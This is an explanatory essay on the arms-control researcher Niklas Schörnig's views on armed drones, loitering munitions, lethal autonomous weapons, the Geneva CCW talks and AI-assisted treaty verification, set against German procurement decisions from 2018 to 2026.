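In 2018 the governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to lease the Heron TP, a drone that can carry weapons, but postponed the decision on whether to arm it (Bayer and Meißner, *Bewaffnete Drohnen*, 2020). It promised to examine the legal and ethical questions thoroughly first. The public part of that examination began only on 11 May 2020, when the defence ministry invited defence experts, lawyers and church representatives to a hearing. In *Bald auch bewaffnete Drohnen für die Bundeswehr?* (2020), a statement from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, the arms control expert Christian Alwardt urged parliament not to approve armed drones until the government had met several conditions.

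In July the ministry strongly recommended arming the drones and published principles for their use. These took up demands from the SPD, but SWP (2020), a research institute that advises the government and parliament, noted that most of them already applied to the Bundeswehr's unarmed drones and other aircraft. In *Heron TP*, Dahlmann (2020), who wrote that analysis, argued that arming this drone was fairly unproblematic in itself but might be a first step towards autonomous weapons. Schörnig had taken much the same view in 2013.

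Peil (2021) reports in *Die Eurodrohne* that the SPD's members of parliament still objected in December 2020, which delayed the decision. Parliament approved weapons for the Heron TP in April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Behörden Spiegel attributes the approval to the impression the war had made.

Parliament thus armed the Heron TP because of a war to which, by Schörnig's argument, the drone was badly suited. The government disagreed. In its December 2022 answer to a parliamentary question, *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, it expected the first armed Heron TPs in mid-2024 and planned to arm their successor, the Eurodrone, and use it for national and alliance defence as well as missions abroad. The Bundeswehr is to have 21 Eurodrones ready for operations in 2032, but according to the same answer, the government plans no systems to protect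 them against enemy threats. Without such protection, a large drone can still watch the Baltic or support troops far from the front, but it can hardly attack an enemy who has working air defences.

The next purchase went through much faster. On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved buying loitering munitions from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence. The first orders totalled about 540 million euros, according to *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa, and the Bundeswehr plans to buy tens of thousands of the weapons in all. They will go first to the German brigade in Lithuania, which is there to deter a Russian attack.

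The committee's limits were financial. It cut the planned total from about 4.4 billion euros to 2 billion, according to Militarnyi's *Bundestag Cuts Funding for Kamikaze Drones for German Army*. Each company may receive up to 1 billion euros before the ministry has to ask parliament again, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that the ministry must also tell parliament what it spends under the seven-year contracts.

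In April the committee approved a third supplier, the arms company Rheinmetall, with a first order of about 298 million euros and a possible total of 2.4 billion. The journalist Franziska Müller (2026) writes in *Berlin approves defence initiatives as domestic industry receives drone and frigate deals* that the munition's software finds targets on the ground and shows them to the operator, and that a soldier gives the final order to attack. The ministry justified the purchase partly on the grounds that the munition keeps soldiers farther from the fighting. Schörnig had warned in 2014 that this argument could justify any weapon, which doesn't mean it is wrong in this case.

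IMI (2026), an anti-militarist group, complained that there was hardly any political debate about the loitering munitions, only a public argument about whether they worked. The Heron TP was debated much more, even though the loitering munitions are the first weapons of their kind in the Bundeswehr and it is buying far more of them than Heron TPs. One reason is surely that defending Lithuania is not a war of choice. Most German objections to armed drones, including Schörnig's that they lower the threshold for war, had concerned interventions far from home.

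### Which limits he proposed

Schörnig proposed limiting remotely flown armed drones rather than banning them. In the testimony he wrote that states have very rarely managed to abolish weapons they had already built and used, and that most of those were weapons of mass destruction. He suggested measures such as stricter export rules within existing agreements, more openness about what states own, and caps on drones' range or payload. States could also bind themselves to use armed drones only to protect their own troops on the ground. He saw no sign of international movement toward any of these measures, but he thought Germany's good reputation in arms control gave it a chance to start the effort.

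The physicist Jürgen Altmann had worked out such limits in more detail in the same Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung volume. He would have preferred to ban all armed uncrewed vehicles, partly because inspectors could check a ban easily. They would check that every armed aircraft had a cockpit and that no aircraft without one had a bomb bay or weapon mounts. Only the United States, Israel, Iran and Britain would have had to give anything up, but he did not expect them to agree.

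As a second-best solution, Altmann wanted to build on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limits numbers of tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Its definition of a combat aircraft does not mention a crew, so armed drones already fell under it. But a tiny armed drone would count as much as a fighter jet, and he feared the treaty would break down if states bought many small ones. He therefore proposed separate weight classes for smaller aircraft, with boundaries at 1,000 kg and 100 kg for fixed-wing models. He also proposed an almost complete ban on uncrewed vehicles smaller than 20 to 50 cm, even unarmed ones. States would declare their stocks every year and admit inspectors. But Russia had suspended the treaty in 2007, so his plan depended on first reviving or replacing it.

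Caps on range or payload also have a technical weakness. JAPCC's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* points out that an uncrewed weapon's capabilities increasingly depend on its software and its links to other systems. An inspector cannot tell from a drone's weight whether it passes targets to an artillery battery. Caps would still have kept the most powerful drones out of some arsenals, which was a reasonable aim when Reapers were the main concern.

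In *Unmanned Systems*, a chapter for a textbook on information technology and peace, Schörnig (2019) presented the whole "robotic revolution" as a challenge for arms control. Within a few years, the war in Ukraine had made that challenge much harder.

### Ukraine and the missed window

In his chapter on drones in the 2024 CNTR Monitor, Schörnig describes the two cheaper kinds of drone that replaced MALE drones in Ukraine. Russia uses the Iranian Shahed, a simple flying bomb that steers by GPS, in place of cruise missiles. Schörnig compares its purpose to that of the German V-1 in the Second World War. At the front, both armies rely on small drones that cost a few hundred to a few thousand euros, fly for about half an hour and reach about ten kilometres. The European Parliament's research service reports that by May 2024, Ukraine's military leadership considered drones the leading cause of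 casualties (EPRS, 2025).

The caps he proposed in 2014 would not affect small drones, because their range and payload are already tiny. Inspectors would also have little to count, since a university's aviation department can build such drones from freely available parts, and 3D printers can make some of them. He found that definitions are also an obstacle. The German government does not count loitering munitions as drones because they fly only once. The United States used the same distinction to reject Russia's claim that American combat drones broke the treaty banning medium-range missiles. Schörnig remarks that states rarely choose technical definitions without political motives. Any treaty on drones would therefore have to name single-use weapons explicitly, or it would miss most of those that matter in Ukraine.

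Schörnig describes export controls as almost the only international rules on military drones. They come from two groups of supplier states whose guidelines are not legally binding. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of drones that can carry more than 500 kg over more than 300 km. In 2020, the United States stopped applying this rule to drones slower than 800 km/h, and the Biden administration kept the change. Medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones are slower than that, so the exception covers the type of drone the rule mattered most for. The other group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, restricts smaller drones if they can stay up for a certain time and fly in strong winds. Many cheap drones probably fall outside this rule because they can't stay up long enough.

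Germany eventually tried to play the role Schörnig had wanted for it when it launched an initiative in 2020 for international principles on the military use of armed drones. According to CNTR, the initiative ended "relatively quickly and quietly". Schörnig concluded that the opportunity to limit armed drones seems to have passed.

An international agreement to limit drones may never have been possible. Schörnig saw no sign of international interest in 2014, when only three states had used armed drones, and the states that led the technology had little reason to give up their advantage. An earlier German initiative might have produced some common principles or more openness about exports, but it would hardly have prevented the spread of small drones, which grew out of a civilian market that no arms control treaty was likely to restrict.

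His advice changed with the circumstances. In 2014 he mainly asked Germany to help prevent the spread of armed drones, but in 2024 he called investment in a broad range of defences against them mandatory. Such investment is expensive. When he wrote, Ukraine had three Patriot air defence systems and needed at least seven, while other European countries had bought only 32 between them. Lasers, nets and jammers may be cheaper against small drones, but an army also needs permission to use them at home. In February 2026 the Bundestag changed the aviation security law to let the Bundeswehr help stop drones over Germany, by force if necessary.

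## What does he say about autonomous weapons, speed and AI in arms control?

Schörnig argued against armed drones partly because of the weapons he expected to follow them. He testified to the defence committee in 2014 that armed drones were the first step onto a slippery slope that would lead "almost inevitably" to lethal autonomous weapons unless governments steered against it.

Schörnig argued that engineers who don't have to protect a pilot can build aircraft that turn harder than a human body could bear and hide better from radar. These features help against other aircraft and air defences, but do little for a patrol that needs air support, which was the purpose under discussion in Germany. Combat against aircraft or air defences may leave only fractions of a second to decide, and a distant operator can't keep up because the control signal takes about one to two seconds to reach the aircraft.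 At 300 metres per second, the aircraft covers 300 to 600 metres in that time. So a state that wants to use everything such an aircraft can do must let the onboard computers decide when to shoot. Schörnig therefore doubted official promises to keep a person in or on the loop.

In their online course unit *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, Schörnig and Sauer still name the signal delay as the main motive for autonomy, and they include in it the time an operator needs to understand the situation and decide. Another motive is that an enemy can jam or hijack the radio link, or use it to find the drone. They also mention a simulated dogfight that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA organised in August 2020, in which an AI beat an Air Force pilot five to nil, though the conditions were not quite even. The pilot had no satellite link to slow him down, so a faster signal alone would probably not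 keep people in charge of a dogfight.

Speed is a much weaker reason for autonomy outside fast air combat. A crew that watches a road for hours from a Heron TP loses little if its command arrives two seconds late. The small drones in Ukraine are flown from a few kilometres away, so jamming is probably a stronger reason to automate them than delay. On land, the obstacle is technical. PRIF's *The Limits of Autonomy* (2024) points out that much of the engineering work on military ground vehicles still goes into achieving full autonomy. "Almost inevitably" is fair for fast air combat, but too strong for military robots in general.

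### Which weapons are already autonomous?

Schörnig told parliament in 2014 that no state yet had fully autonomous lethal systems, so there was still time for preventive arms control. Two years earlier, he and Sauer had described some existing defensive guns as fully autonomous. Both statements can be true if weapons are distinguished by what they shoot at.

Schörnig and Sauer define weapon autonomy by function. Every attack involves finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it for attack and engaging it. Many weapons do some of the early steps without human help, for instance by navigating with GPS, but Schörnig and Sauer call a weapon autonomous only if it selects and engages targets by itself. By that standard the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, is autonomous, and navies have had such guns for decades. Schörnig and Sauer don't think this is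 necessarily a problem, and they see no point in separating "autonomous" from "automatic". They care about which targets a weapon attacks and under what circumstances.

The 2014 testimony dealt with machines that decide on their own to use force against people. Guns like the Phalanx fall outside that description because they are meant to shoot down missiles. The distinction is imperfect because such guns can also hit crewed aircraft, but it explains how Schörnig could call the danger new even though the technology was old. A treaty that banned all autonomous weapons would also take away defences that hardly anyone objects to.

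### Less time to think

The Geneva talks concentrate on weapons that select and attack targets. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military: More than Killer Robots*, Schörnig (2018) argued that military software creates dangers the talks overlook. These dangers can arise even if a person still gives every order to fire.

One danger is that computers and networks accelerate a battle, leaving commanders less time for each decision and more data to consider. To keep up, commanders hand more of the work to computers, which accelerates the battle further. His paper mentions the German Sachsen-class frigate, which can track more than 1,000 airborne targets at once, some of them 400 kilometres away. No crew could follow that many unaided, so its officers already depend on software to direct their attention.

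Schörnig and Sauer give a more complete example, a simulated attack on an enemy ship that General David Goldfein, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, presented at the Dubai Airshow in 2019. A satellite found the ship, and the data went automatically to surveillance aircraft and command posts and then to an American destroyer. The only human decision was whether the destroyer should fire. The person making it had to rely on information that machines had put together, with little time to question it.

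Schörnig thinks this pressure undermines strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. His argument draws heavily on Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer's 2017 article *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, which he cites for the point that arms control had good reasons to slow critical processes down. The extreme case is a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other so quickly that nobody can step in before a crisis becomes a war. Schörnig and Sauer write that many countries see this risk as the biggest incentive to regulate.

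The usual reply is that a slow defender loses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Countries Take Small Steps Toward Limiting Lethal Autonomous Weapons* quotes David van Weel, a NATO official, on a hypothetical attack by a swarm of drones: "you need AI in that case in order to be able to counter AI". A better version of this reply is that a defence that works at machine speed may give political leaders more time and so make a crisis safer, because a government whose forces can survive the first blow doesn't have to answer it at once.

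This reply is convincing for guns that shoot down missiles, which Schörnig and Sauer accept anyway. It is less convincing for weapons that hunt the other side's launchers, ships or aircraft, because these give the opponent a reason to fire before losing them. But the same software can often serve both purposes, and a rival can't see which one it serves. Van Weel's point is therefore a good reason not to give up fast defences unilaterally, but it doesn't show that everyone is safer if nobody accepts limits.

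The other danger in the 2018 paper is that software fails or someone tampers with it. As an army relies more on algorithms, unforeseen behaviour becomes more likely, especially in the extreme conditions of a crisis. Schörnig adds that attackers have broken into systems once considered secure. Speed makes such failures worse because it leaves less time to notice them.

Schörnig and Sauer report that some experts fear a state fighting for its survival would use untested military AI to gain an advantage. Schörnig's "silver bullet" argument was about wars of choice, where governments are tempted to use robots because little is at stake. The temptation these experts fear is greatest when a state's survival is at stake, so a public wary of distant interventions offers no protection against it.

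The paper describes how escalation could happen but cites no crisis in which it did. Its complaint about the narrow debate has lost some of its force. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI as a whole since 2023, including in the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. In early 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by February 2025. Its recommended measures include training users properly and ensuring that a system can be switched off if it does not behave as intended. These measures address failures better than speed, because people need time to switch a system off.

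### The case for a ban

In 2018 Schörnig wanted states to redouble their efforts to negotiate a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He wrote that it "would be worth a try" to bring in the industry representatives who had spoken out against such weapons, because the diplomats needed their technical knowledge.

Supporters of a ban have legal and ethical reasons. The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to refrain from attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Critics doubt that a computer can make either judgement. Schörnig and Sauer write that few if any experts in the relevant fields believe machines can yet do so reliably, and that image recognition is easy to manipulate. This objection could weaken as the technology improves. Supporters also appeal to human dignity, arguing that no machine should decide to kill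 a person, however accurate it becomes. Schörnig and Sauer add that a society which no longer has to concern itself with the act of killing risks losing touch with humanitarian norms.

The United States objected that autonomous weapons might improve compliance with the law of war. That may be true of some weapons, but only evidence about particular weapons could show whether it is. Russia argued that a ban was premature while so much about the technology was uncertain. This is a weak argument against preventive arms control, which has to come before the uncertainty is gone.

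Schörnig and Sauer describe a compromise that many participants in Geneva find promising. States would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and any whose effects nobody can foresee or control. They would allow autonomous attacks on other military targets within limits of time and place, so that people keep meaningful control. This partly meets the American objection, because the most useful defensive systems would remain legal.

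The kind of human control required depends on the case. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, for a limited time and in a limited area, may not need approval for each shot. If a weapon searches for targets in a cluttered area and nobody knows in advance when it will strike, people have to decide when, where and with what to attack. Schörnig and Sauer want designers to build this control into the weapon and commanders to preserve it in use. That is sensible, but very hard to verify. An inspector can see whether an aircraft has a cockpit, but can't tell from the outside whether an officer approved last week's attack or whether a software update has removed the need for approval.

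### The talks in Geneva

Schörnig was fairly hopeful in 2014, a few weeks after the first informal talks under the CCW. No state had spoken in favour of developing autonomous weapons for use against people, and states seemed to be moving towards agreement on meaningful human control. The German coalition agreement called for outlawing such weapons, and he urged the government to play a more active part. The talks became official in 2017, when states set up a group of governmental experts.

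In the course unit, Schörnig and Sauer are more sober. They see diplomats converging on what the problem is, but find political will lacking. They contrast autonomy with blinding lasers, an exotic weapon that armies could give up without losing much. Landmines and cluster munitions were harder to give up, but many states thought they could do without them or partly replace them. Armed forces, by contrast, expect autonomy to change war as much as the combustion engine did when it replaced the horse. Sauer, writing alone, thinks the consensus needed in Geneva was out of reach even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that an agreement on more or less binding limits in the foreseeable future is more than unlikely. He wants Germany to stop waiting and adopt a binding strategy of its own.

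The expert group finished three years of work in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the final report as significantly watered down, but says a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch has a stake in the matter because it helped found the campaign for a ban. But its account of growing support fits the vote on 29 October, when 163 countries backed a UN resolution on the subject.

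In the same month, diplomats argued about the timetable. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They did agree to start developing rules but left open whether these will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat (2026) in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

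Drafting would be some progress, because states would have to argue over wording, including what counts as an autonomous weapon. But the CCW works by consensus, so one objection in Geneva can block agreement despite the 163 votes in New York. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, but probably without the leading military powers. Such a treaty might strengthen the norm that machines should not kill people, but it would do little about flash wars, because the states most able to start one would not have joined.

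### AI as an inspector's tool

In his 2018 paper, Schörnig also wrote that AI could help inspectors discover violations faster and more accurately, and so deter states from cheating. He developed the idea in *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a book he edited with the computer scientist Thomas Reinhold. Its subtitle calls machine learning "Janus-faced", after the Roman god with two faces. AI may make traditional arms control less effective or even useless, but it may also provide new ways to verify agreements.

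The editors took up a theme from Allan Din's *Arms and Artificial Intelligence* (1987). Din warned of control failures and accidental war, but also thought AI could strengthen arms control. In his day, AI meant expert systems, which follow long chains of rules and always give the same answer to the same input. Machine learning instead finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and often nobody can say exactly which pattern produced a result.

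The book's fifteen chapters first cover the technology and its military uses, then particular fields, including chemical, biological, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. In the final part, which spans these fields, Reinhold asks how states could control military AI itself. Schörnig's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as an Arms Control Tool* (2022), covers the general opportunities and challenges for verification.

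EUNPDC eLearning's *Arms control and EDT*, the part of the course unit on verification, cites this chapter when it describes experiments with AI. Software can compare satellite images to spot a growing military base, help to distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake, and translate documents for inspectors. In an internal poll at the International Atomic Energy Agency, 86% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that AI could help with surveillance under the agency's safeguards, its checks on civilian nuclear programmes. The poll measured staff opinion and does not show how well the software works.

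Trade data, which Schörnig suggested in 2018, illustrate the difficulties. A state that secretly builds weapons of mass destruction has to buy equipment, much of which also has innocent uses. One purchase of vacuum pumps means little, but it is more suspicious if the buyer has no obvious need for them and also orders special steel through a middleman. Software can search for such combinations in far more records than any official could read.

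Suppose an agency screens a million exports, of which 100 serve a secret weapons programme. The software flags 95 of those 100, and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent ones:

false alarms = 1% × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are correct = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 out of 100 alarms would be false, although the software sounds very accurate. For half the alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent export in 10,500. The screening would still be useful, because officials would examine about 10,000 cases instead of a million. A second, equally accurate check, perhaps of satellite images, would leave about 90 real cases and 100 false ones, but only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both are biased against the same country, the second adds little.

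False alarms are harder to resolve when the software doesn't explain its results. An official who knows why it flagged an export can ask the buyer about it and perhaps close the case within a day. With only a score, the official doesn't know what to check. The accused government can say that a rival's data distorted the result, and the other members of the treaty can't tell whether that is true. The eLearning chapter leaves open whether states would accept findings from "opaque" algorithms, and says most commentators want AI to assist human officials, not replace them.

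Better models would not solve all of these problems. Schörnig and Sauer cite the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who in 2018 called machine learning "greedy" for data and "brittle" when applied to an unfamiliar task. AI has become far more capable since, but secret weapons programmes are still rare, so there are few known cases to learn from. A government that knows what the software looks for can also change its purchasing to avoid detection. The eLearning chapter concludes that new technology is unlikely to make up for a lack of trust between the parties.

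Schörnig also co-wrote the *CNTR Monitor 2025*, which focuses on AI, with fifteen others. According to the idw press release (2025), it deals with systems already in use or close to it rather than distant doomsday scenarios. AI already helps armed forces find and select targets and plan missions, and it can destabilise by speeding up combat, as Schörnig argued in 2018. The Monitor also discusses using AI to check ceasefires. According to PEASEC's *CNTR Monitor 2025* (2025), the report also covers the risk of misuse in biotechnology and chemistry, and the race for AI supremacy and the dependencies it creates.

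In June 2026, the Friedensgutachten, an annual report by German peace research institutes to which Schörnig has contributed in the past, recommended that Germany hold a workshop on AI in verification. The workshop is meant to start an international process, because AI can help with verification only if other states accept it. They would have to agree on who supplies the training data, how many false alarms are tolerable and what an accused government is entitled to see.
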